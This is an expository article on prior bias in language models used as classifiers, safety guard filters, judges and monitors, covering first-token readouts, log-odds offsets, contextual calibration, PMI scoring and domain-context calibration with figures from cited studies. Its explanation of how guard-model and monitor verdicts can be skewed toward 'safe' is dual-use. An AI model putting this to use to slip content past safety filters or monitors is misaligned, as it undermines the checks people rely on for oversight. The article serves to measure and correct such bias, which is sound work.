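# Prior bias in the answers of language models used as classifiers, judges and monitors

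## How a verdict is read from a language model

Language models are programs that learn to predict how a text continues. Developers also use them as classifiers, which return a verdict instead of prose. For example, before a message reaches a chatbot, a second model can receive it with an instruction to judge whether it is safe. Software then compares the probability that the model's reply begins with "safe" to the probability that it begins with "unsafe", and uses the result to decide whether to let the message through. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source filter of this kind.

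A model used as a classifier, judge or monitor may tend to favour one answer regardless of the input. This tendency is called prior bias. It can come from the wording of the answers, the order of the options, or the examples in the prompt (the text the model receives). A filter biased toward "safe" will pass some borderline messages that it would otherwise have stopped, and the bias can't be detected from a single verdict.

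AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, uses such verdicts in several ways. A guard model is a language model tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A judge compares or scores other models' answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge is called a grader, and the model can pick up its biases. A monitor reads another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags suspected misconduct. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use typed decision models for some of this work. These models return a probability for each option the caller supplies and write no text.

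### From logits to a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, ranging from a single character to a whole word. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

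For a verdict, most of the vocabulary is beside the point. The software keeps only the answer tokens, the pieces of text whose probability counts as the model's verdict, and renormalises, dividing each probability by their total so that they again sum to one. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe", the formula in Wang and Li's filter comes to:

P(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s)))

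P(unsafe) depends only on the difference u − s, which is the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe", the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, +1 means about 73% "unsafe" and +3 about 95%. The filter blocks a message when P(unsafe) reaches a threshold. Wang and Li suggest 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how strict the operator wants to be. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same calculation to nine guard models, whose answer tokens are "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no", depending on the model.

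### Three readouts

A readout is the procedure that turns a model's output into a verdict. The calculation above is a first-token readout, which compares the probabilities of the allowed answers at the first position of the reply. The model generates no text, so this readout takes little compute, and it gives a graded score. However, it needs access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, notes that OpenAI's interface to GPT-4o exposed the 20 most likely tokens, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 had no such function.

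Renormalising can also hide the fact that the model was about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked for a forecast of how many readers in a hundred would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. In one case the small model Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", because it had started to answer the quoted question. The five allowed replies together received about five trillionths of the probability. Renormalised, they still formed a plausible-looking distribution, but across three Qwen3 models the resulting forecasts distinguished readers who answered correctly from those who didn't no better than chance.

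Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, which is the total probability on the first tokens of the allowed answers before renormalising. They started each model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", which raised the median option mass above one half on all nine models they scored, though the forecasts remained poor. Correcting for prior bias would not have raised the option mass, because it only redistributes probability among the allowed answers.

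The tokens themselves cause two smaller problems. A label is the name of a class as the model must write or score it. It may span several tokens, and two labels that begin with the same token are indistinguishable at the first position. The first token can also match a label without being meant as the answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that opens "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token readout would score as A.

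The second readout, generate-and-parse, lets the model write its reply and has a program search the text for the verdict. It works with any model that returns text, and it lets the model reason before giving a verdict. But the program has to handle whatever the model writes, and *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) calls this procedure brittle to formatting, casing and verbosity. It also yields a decision without a probability, a complaint Wang and Li make about a competing guard model, Qwen3Guard, which writes out lines such as "Safety: Safe". (A developer with access to that model's weights could in principle read the probabilities just after "Safety:", so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.) Where only the text is available, one can look for a prior bias by counting how often each answer occurs over many inputs, or by measuring the flip rate, the share of items whose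 verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options.

A typed decision model has a built-in readout. TypeSafe released the first such model, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026). The caller sends a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a number for each option. In an example from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), the text is a customer's complaint that an app crashes on startup, and the model returns 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery.

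Jev's internals are secret, but Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe how two open imitations work. The software inserts a marker token into the input for each option. A decision head, a small component that replaces the text output, computes one score at each marker, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes in its formal definition that one scoring function has to serve all the options, because the caller may supply any number of them. Other open versions compare the logits of option letters, so they are first-token readouts with a tidier interface. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers and found no sign that the typed readout by itself improves accuracy over ordinary label probabilities.

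The choice of readout can still matter a good deal, so an accuracy figure describes a model and a readout together. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic support tickets where the rule for escalating a ticket appeared only in the definitions of the options. With ordinary option names, the first-token readout was right 80% of the time and generate-and-parse 93%. When the names contradicted the definitions, the first-token readout did better, with 83% against 79% for generate-and-parse.

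### Evidence and offset

For two possible answers, a simple model separates what the input contributes from everything else:

log-odds = evidence from the input + offset

The evidence term is how much the message itself counts for or against "unsafe". The offset is the combined effect of the labels, the instructions, the examples and the order of the options, and it measures the size of the prior bias in log-odds. If the offset is zero, a model with no evidence gives both verdicts equal probability.

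Researchers who study judges use the same equation. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) writes the log-odds that answer A beats answer B as the difference in ability between the two models that wrote them, plus a constant γ for position and further terms for other biases. On MT-Bench, a set of judged conversations, γ is estimated at −0.165, which means that the first of two otherwise equal answers wins about 46% of the time. The printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but it is so lopsided around the estimate that the upper bound is probably missing a minus sign. More comparisons of the same kind would make the skewed result more precise but would not remove the skew.

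One can calculate a judge's offset by asking it to compare the same two answers in both orders. Suppose that a positive verdict favours the first slot, and that with the candidate answer first, the verdict equals q + b, where q is the real preference for the candidate and b is the preference for the first slot. After a swap the candidate is second, so the verdict is −q + b. Half the sum of the two verdicts gives b, and half the difference gives q. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies this to verdicts on a five-step scale from −2 to +2. For a DeepSeek judge that compared candidates with a fixed reference answer, q averaged −0.52 and b −0.33. The judge therefore preferred the reference, as expected, but also favoured whichever answer came second. The calculation assumes that the steps of the scale are equally wide, and it becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale.

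Leaving the offset out of the equation also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. If a judge nearly always picks the first slot, its verdicts hardly change with quality, and an analyst who ignores position will conclude that it cannot tell good answers from bad. In *OSCAR* (2026), the fitted sensitivity to quality drops from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect grows from 0 to 4 in log-odds, but it stays at 1 when the equation includes position.

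Removing an offset is the same operation as moving the decision threshold. Suppose a guard model has an offset of +1.2 toward "unsafe", so that it returns 77% "unsafe" when it has no evidence at all. Three invented messages show the effect:

| Evidence | Log-odds with offset | P(unsafe) with offset | Verdict at 0.5 | P(unsafe) without offset | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 | safe | 0.12 | safe |
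| −0.4 | +0.8 | 0.69 | unsafe | 0.40 | safe |
| +1.5 | +2.7 | 0.94 | unsafe | 0.82 | unsafe |

The operator could get the same verdicts by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.77 instead of subtracting 1.2 from every log-odds. The messages scored 0.31 and 0.69 fall below the new threshold and the one scored 0.94 stays above it, so only the verdict on the 0.69 message changes. Neither correction changes the ranking of the messages from least to most suspicious, so a measure based only on ranking cannot detect a constant offset.

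In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, label film reviews as positive or negative. With one of their prompts, it called far too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68, a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, made it 94% accurate. They used the correct answers to find that threshold. Their method, contextual calibration, is one way to estimate the offset without those answers, using the model's reply to a content-free input such as "N/A".

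All this assumes that the offset is the same for every input. If it changes, for example by growing with message length or differing between topics, subtracting a single value will not remove it.

### Three things that resemble prior bias

A lean toward one answer can be justified. If one message in a hundred is unsafe, the log-odds that a message is unsafe, before reading it, are ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and a filter should start from there. On a test set where half the messages are unsafe, the same starting point would make the filter miss many of them. Whether an offset is an error depends on how common each answer is where the model will be used. Forcing an even split on a blank input amounts to assuming that both answers are equally common.

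An overconfident model multiplies its log-odds by too large a factor. A factor of two turns a probability of 0.69 into 0.83, but doesn't change the verdict if the threshold is 0.5. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighting each bin by its size. Among the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested, the lowest average error for classifying prompts was 14.4%, and several models gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by a constant. This shrinks an offset along with the evidence and never changes which of two answers is more probable.

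A model may also respond to features of the content that should not count. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had typed decision models choose between two answers of known quality, then rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone. The accuracy of a typical model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone and length are part of the input, so they distort the evidence term in the equation, and testing with a blank input will not reveal their effect. Swapping the order of the two answers does not isolate it either, because each answer keeps its length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows formally that comparisons in both orders identify a judge's constant preference for a position but cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for its length.

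### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" refers to two aims in this literature. Zhao and colleagues use it in the sense used for instruments, such as a kitchen scale that shows 40 grams when empty and needs zeroing. Contextual calibration zeroes a classifier in the same way, and they state in a footnote that this goal differs from the statistical one. Confidence calibration, the statistical sense, means making stated probabilities match how often the model is right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

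A model can meet either standard and fail the other. A model that splits evenly on a blank input but reports 99% confidence on every real one, and is right on 80% of them, has a good zero but poor confidence calibration. If one message in a hundred is unsafe, a filter that returns "1% unsafe" for every message has perfect confidence calibration, but its output doesn't depend on what the message says and it will never catch an unsafe one. Lukassen and colleagues also found that good confidence calibration did not protect typed decision models from bias.

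Pooling test sets can also hide an offset. In a study of alignment-failure detection that Tang and Zheng review, Jev's expected calibration error was only 0.047 when all the test sets were pooled. The median across individual test sets was 0.168, because the model's average probability on each set differed from that set's base rate.

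## GPT-3 sorting reviews and topics in 2021

GPT-3 could perform a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain two reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", then a third for the model to label. The method needs very little labelled data, and switching tasks only requires changing the prompt. However, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt that should not matter, and they traced much of this variation to prior bias.

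They tested GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion. Six of their datasets were for classification. SST-2 contains film reviews, AGNews has news articles on four topics, and DBPedia has short descriptions in fourteen categories. TREC contains questions, which the model sorts by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. In CB and RTE, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. They also used LAMA, which tests recall of facts with unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in", and two datasets (ATIS and MIT Movies) where the model copies a detail, such as an airline or a director's name, from a sentence.

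### The same examples in a different order

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four labelled reviews and ran the smallest GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Even with only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the two were swapped.

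Longer prompts and larger models did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with sixteen examples, and going from no examples to one lowered the smallest GPT-3's accuracy on DBPedia from 36.0% to 25.9%. The researchers also wrote fifteen prompt templates for film reviews, some laid out as questions and answers and others as conversations or web pages. Some templates did better than others on average, but accuracy varied with the choice of examples in all of them.

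A model that scores 93% with one ordering can clearly tell good reviews from bad. The poor orderings must therefore have hidden this ability, as one would expect from a large offset.

### Where the offset came from

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the most common answer among the examples in the prompt. When a prompt contained more positive than negative reviews, the smallest GPT-3 called most test reviews positive, although only half of them were. With a single example, it often repeated that example's label, which explains why one example can give worse accuracy than none. On LAMA, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

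Newer models have the same bias. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images and found that their rate of diagnosing a condition rose roughly linearly as more of the examples in the prompt showed it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. With two "Yes" and two "No" examples, it accepted about as many answers as human annotators did. With three "Yes" examples, it accepted 86% on one dataset, where the humans accepted 56.5%, and 83% on another, where they accepted 63.5%. Three "No" examples did not cause a matching drop in acceptance.

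Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favors "Yes", so "No" examples only cancel that bias. This is hard to reconcile with the judge's near-human acceptance rate with balanced examples. Each skew was also tested with only one set of four examples, and the "Yes" set had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry is less certain than the inflation.

Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can prevail even when most of the examples have a different answer. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. On LAMA, it gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points too often.

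This may have weakened in newer models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve examples left the average margin between answers unchanged. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of the text, still weighted late examples more heavily, but others offset them. Shuffling could still have large effects in particular cases if those effects cancel out on average. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models the same balanced examples in different arrangements, using various pairs of words as labels. One model answered "cat" for at least 82% of inputs when "cat" and "dog" examples alternated, and for at most 17% when the examples were grouped by label.

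Common token bias is a preference for answers that are frequent in the text a model was trained on. DBPedia has the same number of items in each category, but GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the fourteen categories, how often GPT-3 predicted a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how common the label's name is. With so few data points, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

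The preference for certain words is well supported, but word frequency now looks like a poor explanation of it. Guo and Yuan counted 14 cases where a model gave one label almost regardless of the input and one label word was at least two and a half times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common word in 7 of them, no better than chance. The model's own preference, measured before it saw any examples, was a better predictor and correctly predicted the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 cases.

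### Contextual calibration, step by step

According to Zhao and colleagues, the usual result of all three biases is a simple shift in the model's probabilities. If so, one can correct it without knowing which bias caused it. They start from a general formula for adjusting probabilities:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of renormalised label probabilities, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants. They restrict W to its diagonal, so that each label's probability gets its own weight and the labels do not mix. Normally one would fit W and b to labelled data. To avoid needing any, they kept the prompt with its examples and put "N/A" in place of the review. One such prompt gave 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Since "N/A" says nothing about a film, they reasoned that both labels should have scored 50%, and chose weights that make the two scores equal:

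W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, b = 0

p_cf stands for the probabilities on the content-free input, so the formula divides each label's probability by what that label gets for "N/A". The weights are 1/0.618 = 1.62 for Positive and 1/0.382 = 2.62 for Negative. For "N/A" itself, both scores come out at 1, as intended.

Now suppose that a real review gets 55% Positive. Its weighted scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for Negative, so the verdict flips. Dividing by their sum gives about 43% Positive. A review at 70% Positive gets scores of 1.13 and 0.79, which come to about 59%, and its verdict stands. (The softmax in the general formula never changes which score is larger, so it has no effect on the verdict.)

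The content-free input has log-odds of ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48, which the method subtracts from the log-odds of every input. The first review goes from +0.20 to −0.28 and the second from +0.85 to +0.37. Moving the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.618 would give the same verdicts. The 0.48 applies to only one prompt, so changing the examples, their order or the template requires a new measurement.

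In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. They chose this combination because it did best on AGNews, then used it for all the other datasets, so the method benefited somewhat from labelled data on AGNews.

For tasks where the model writes an answer, they adjusted the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens at the first position. Subtracting the content-free probabilities (W is the identity matrix and b is −p_cf) worked better here than dividing by them. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that division gives enormous weights to tokens with almost no probability on the content-free input, so small errors in those probabilities can decide the answer.

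Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, describe the difference geometrically. On a plot of one label's score against the other's, division rotates the line that separates the verdicts and subtraction shifts it. When there are only two labels and their probabilities sum to one, both versions give the same verdict, because each picks the label that gained probability compared with the content-free input. With three labels they can disagree. In an invented example, the content-free input gives the labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and a real input gives them 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08. Subtraction picks the second label, which gained 0.12, and division picks the third, which grew by a factor of 1.6.

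The method also assumes short labels. For a label of several tokens, Zhao and colleagues used only the first token, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, extended the division to whole labels. On a DBPedia test with Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) from 83.4 to 1.0. Long labels have tiny probabilities on a blank input, so dividing by them pushes nearly every answer toward the longest labels. Taking the average probability per token (a geometric mean) before dividing fixed this and raised the score to 92.5.

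### Gains and losses

In the main test, Zhao and colleagues used one fixed template per dataset and five random sets of examples, with the order of the examples and the mix of labels also random. The table shows GPT-3's average accuracy (%) on the classification datasets before and after correction.

| Dataset | Model size | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
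| AGNews | 2.7B | 44.7 → 63.2 | 33.0 → 59.6 | 43.3 → 71.1 | 50.8 → 72.7 |
| AGNews | 175B | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 31.0 → 38.8 | 24.3 → 36.8 | 25.8 → 38.6 | 29.3 → 44.3 |
| TREC | 175B | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| CB | 2.7B | 44.6 → 50.0 | 33.8 → 33.0 | 43.5 → 54.2 | 43.9 → 53.0 |
| CB | 175B | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
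| RTE | 2.7B | 44.8 → 49.5 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 44.0 → 54.5 | 49.2 → 54.8 |
| RTE | 175B | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 36.0 → 38.7 | 25.9 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 72.6 → 74.8 |
| DBPedia | 175B | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |

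Most of the gains are large, and some exceed 30 points, the maximum stated in the abstract. Averaged over the six datasets, the correction added about 17 points to the largest model with no examples but only 6 with eight examples. The smallest GPT-3 gained 9 points with no examples and 14 with eight. For the largest model, then, examples provided some of the same improvement as the correction, perhaps because they show which answers are expected.

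On RTE, which has two possible answers, the smallest model's accuracy never rose above 54.8%, even after correction. Removing an offset can't add information that the model lacks. The correction also reduced the harm from adding a single example less than Zhao and colleagues say. They report that in three out of four cases it removed the drop in accuracy from no examples to one. In the table, the smallest GPT-3's accuracy drops on four datasets without correction. With correction, the drop disappears only on DBPedia, shrinks on AGNews and TREC, and grows on CB.

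GPT-2 had the clearest losses. With no examples, the correction lowered its accuracy on CB from 44.6% to 17.9% and on DBPedia from 64.3% to 58.3%. With four or eight examples, the correction raised its accuracy on all six datasets. For fact recall and copying, the correction made little difference once the model had a few examples. On LAMA, the largest GPT-3 gained 6.6 points with no examples and changed by 0.2 points or less once it had examples. The 13-billion-parameter model made almost no errors at copying departure days after one example, and the correction lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 95.5%.

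Accuracy also varied less in most cases. With four examples on AGNews, the largest model's standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. The researchers also used the correct answers to find the best possible diagonal W for AGNews, and contextual calibration came close to it.

Every content-free input improved accuracy, but the size of the gain varied. With one example on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% uncorrected, 74.2% with "N/A", 72.9% with the empty string and 79.0% with the three-input average. The word "the" gave 69.1%, while "the man." gave 79.4% and a string of random letters 79.3%. On AGNews, accuracy rose from 48.5% to between 57.3% and 66.5%, depending on the input. It would be hard to predict from the inputs themselves that "the man." would work so much better than "the".

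In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with two examples in the prompt. Contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes/no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on exam questions answered with A, B, C or D. A version trained to follow instructions was less biased on all ten datasets, and calibration changed its accuracy by −1.7 to +4.4 points. Contextual calibration is therefore less useful for models of this kind, although researchers have since tried it on guard models.

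### Surface form competition

Also in 2021, Holtzman, West and colleagues proposed a similar correction for a different reason in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions where the model scores the text of each option. One example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase, so "Puddle" can score highest. They call this surface form competition because different wordings of one idea compete for the same probability.

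Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability given only the task domain:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain prompt)

The domain prompt is usually the last words of the full prompt, such as "the answer is:". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the full prompt gives "Puddle" a probability of 0.001 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.0002, while "the answer is:" alone gives them 0.0001 and 0.000001. The question has made "Puddle" 10 times as likely and "Whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely, so the method selects "Whirlpool bath". The logarithm of each ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question and that answer, a measure of how much one raises the probability of the other.

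Contextual calibration does nearly the same thing as the PMI score when the prompt has no examples and the content-free input is an empty string. When the prompt has examples, contextual calibration leaves them in place while measuring the offset, so the offset includes majority label bias and recency bias. The short domain prompt used for the PMI score mainly captures the model's preference for the wording of an option. But the PMI score also works when the options change from question to question and there is no fixed set of labels to calibrate.

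Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 in eight sizes on 16 sets of questions. Their scoring method was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets, depending on the model. It also beat contextual calibration on four of the five datasets where they could compare the two on the largest GPT-3. But they took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues, who had used different templates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the wording. The wording could matter as much as either correction. On AGNews with no examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 75.4% uncorrected with Holtzman and colleagues' template. With Zhao and colleagues' template, it scored 43.9% uncorrected and 73.9% corrected.

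To show that competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. In the original form, the model continues "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed form, it starts from one of the two reasons and predicts that the bar closed, so it always scores the same words and no other wording competes with them. If competition had been lowering the model's uncorrected accuracy, reversing the questions should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The PMI score helped on the original questions for most models, but this experiment is weak evidence that competition was the reason.

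Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between synonyms can change a model's answer. If the best option has a probability of 0.55 and the next 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, the first would still win. In models tuned to follow instructions, listing the options in the prompt and adding two examples left at most 5% of questions where competition could change the answer. For models that did better with the options listed, the PMI score generally lowered accuracy.

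Researchers still use the score for some benchmarks where models do not see the options. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, compared it with other scoring rules on several benchmarks. It was the best choice for two thirds of the models on one benchmark and for none on another. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three sets of questions, with "Answer:" as the domain prompt.

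### Does a blank input deserve equal probabilities?

Zhao and colleagues assume that an ideal model would give every label the same probability when the input is "N/A", and they test this assumption only through its effect on accuracy. Equal probabilities suit SST-2 and DBPedia, where the classes are equally common. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model's prior seems to contain useful information. Dividing by the prior probability of each option lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correct answers are often stock phrases, to which a language model already assigns high probability.

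Even where an even split is the right target, a model's preference on a blank input may differ from its preference on real ones. The gap between "the" and "the man." suggests this, because the two would have given similar results if both measured the same offset. Guo and Yuan looked at 45 cases where a model gave at least 80% of inputs the same label despite balanced examples. Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance in 16 of them, while subtracting the average log-odds of the test inputs did so in all 45. That is partly automatic, because subtracting an average tends to leave about half the values on each side, but accuracy also recovered in 36 cases. In those, the model could still tell the classes apart, and a single constant was enough to correct it. The constant from the blank input was often too small. In the most extreme cases, contextual calibration never worked when the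 blank input accounted for less than 55% of the average preference on the test inputs.

A blank input can also favor one answer over another. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a task compares two texts and both read "N/A", the model's answer may reflect the fact that they match.

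## Entailment questions, where a blank input misleads

QNLI is a dataset of questions paired with sentences, and the model has to decide whether each sentence contains the answer to its question. One question asks what state a civil war left Afghanistan's economy in, and the sentence says that the war made Afghanistan "one of the poorest countries on earth". The correct verdict is "entailment", the field's term for one text following from another, rather than "not entailment". Contextual calibration divides the model's probability for each verdict by the probability it gives that verdict when the input is "N/A". This method aims for an even balance between the verdicts, and the two are about equally common in QNLI. Yet when Zhou and colleagues applied it to PaLM 2-S, a small version of Google's 2023 language model, accuracy on QNLI fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

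### Why "N/A" is not neutral here

A QNLI prompt has one slot for the question and one for the sentence, and contextual calibration puts "N/A" in both. If the identical texts push the model toward "entailment", as Zhou and colleagues suggest, the method corrects for a bias that the model doesn't have on real inputs.

Suppose a model has no offset on real pairs but gives the "N/A" pair a probability of 80% for "entailment" (the numbers here are invented). Contextual calibration subtracts ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 from the log-odds of every pair, which introduces an offset of −1.39 on real pairs. If the model correctly gave a real pair 70% for "entailment", the correction lowers that to 37% and makes the verdict wrong.

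The direction of the error is less certain than this explanation implies. In the example, the corrected model answers "not entailment" too often, but Zhou and colleagues report that PaLM 2's corrected predictions leaned toward "entailment". That would happen if PaLM 2 had given the "N/A" pair too high a score for "not entailment", which is also plausible because a sentence that reads "N/A" doesn't answer any question.

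*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats "not entailment" as the correct answer whenever one of the two texts is missing. On that view, a blank pair has an easy, correct answer, so even a perfect model would not split evenly between the labels.

Li and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, an open model, often answered "entailment" when it saw only one of the texts. On SciTail, a set of science questions, over 90% of its wrong verdicts matched the verdict it gave for the second text alone. Their method, task calibration, uses these one-text verdicts as the baseline for each item:

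score(y) = p(y | both) × log[ p(y | both)² / (p(y | first) × p(y | second)) ]

A label scores well if it is probable given both texts and less probable given either one alone. The method needs two extra runs of the model per item. On QNLI, it corrected 61% of the wrong verdicts, but accuracy rose by only 3 to 15 points, depending on the model, so the method must also have overturned many correct verdicts.

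### Random words from the task's own texts

Before Zhou and colleagues published these results, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, had found another problem with "N/A". They sort label biases by source. Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label's name, whatever the prompt. Context-label bias comes from the prompt's template and examples, so it includes majority label bias and recency bias. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts to be classified. For instance, medical notes mostly describe people with health problems, so ordinary medical words may push a model toward "sick", even in a note about a healthy patient.

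Their main example is a set of tweets that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had to label "hate" or "neutral". Given random English words, GPT-J preferred neither label. Given random words from the tweets, it put 95% on "hate". They measure domain-label bias as the distance between these two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task)|

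If the split on English words is exactly even, this comes to 0.45 out of a maximum of 1 for the tweets. "N/A" contains none of the tweets' vocabulary, so contextual calibration misses this part of the offset.

Domain-context calibration measures it as follows. The software collects the words of the task's unlabelled texts and draws from them at random until it has a text of average length. It puts this text in the prompt, after any worked examples, and records the probability of each label. It repeats this M times and averages the results:

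P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ P(y | random text j)

For each real input x, the verdict is the label with the largest P(y | x) / P̄(y). Fei and colleagues used 20 random texts, and drawing the words from about 50 unlabelled texts was enough.

They tested domain-context calibration on 24 datasets, with eight examples in the prompt. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones. Domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's average from 48.9 to 59.1, while contextual calibration raised it to 50.1. On the hate-speech tweets, GPT-J's score rose from 32.8 to 61.2, compared with 36.4 for contextual calibration. Larger models had the same problem. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 36.8 on these tweets uncorrected and 59.0 after domain-context calibration.

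Fei and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's average score, which suggests that "N/A" biases the model toward some labels even in tasks with only one text. On film and product reviews, for example, correcting with "N/A" left GPT-J biased toward "positive". Longer random texts helped further, and drawing the words from the task itself brought another large gain.

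Labels unrelated to the subject can also avoid domain-label bias. When the tweets were labeled "X" and "Y", correcting with random English words worked about as well as correcting with random words from the tweets. But the best score came from the labels "neutral" and "hate" with domain-context calibration, so meaningful labels seem to help the model once the bias is corrected.

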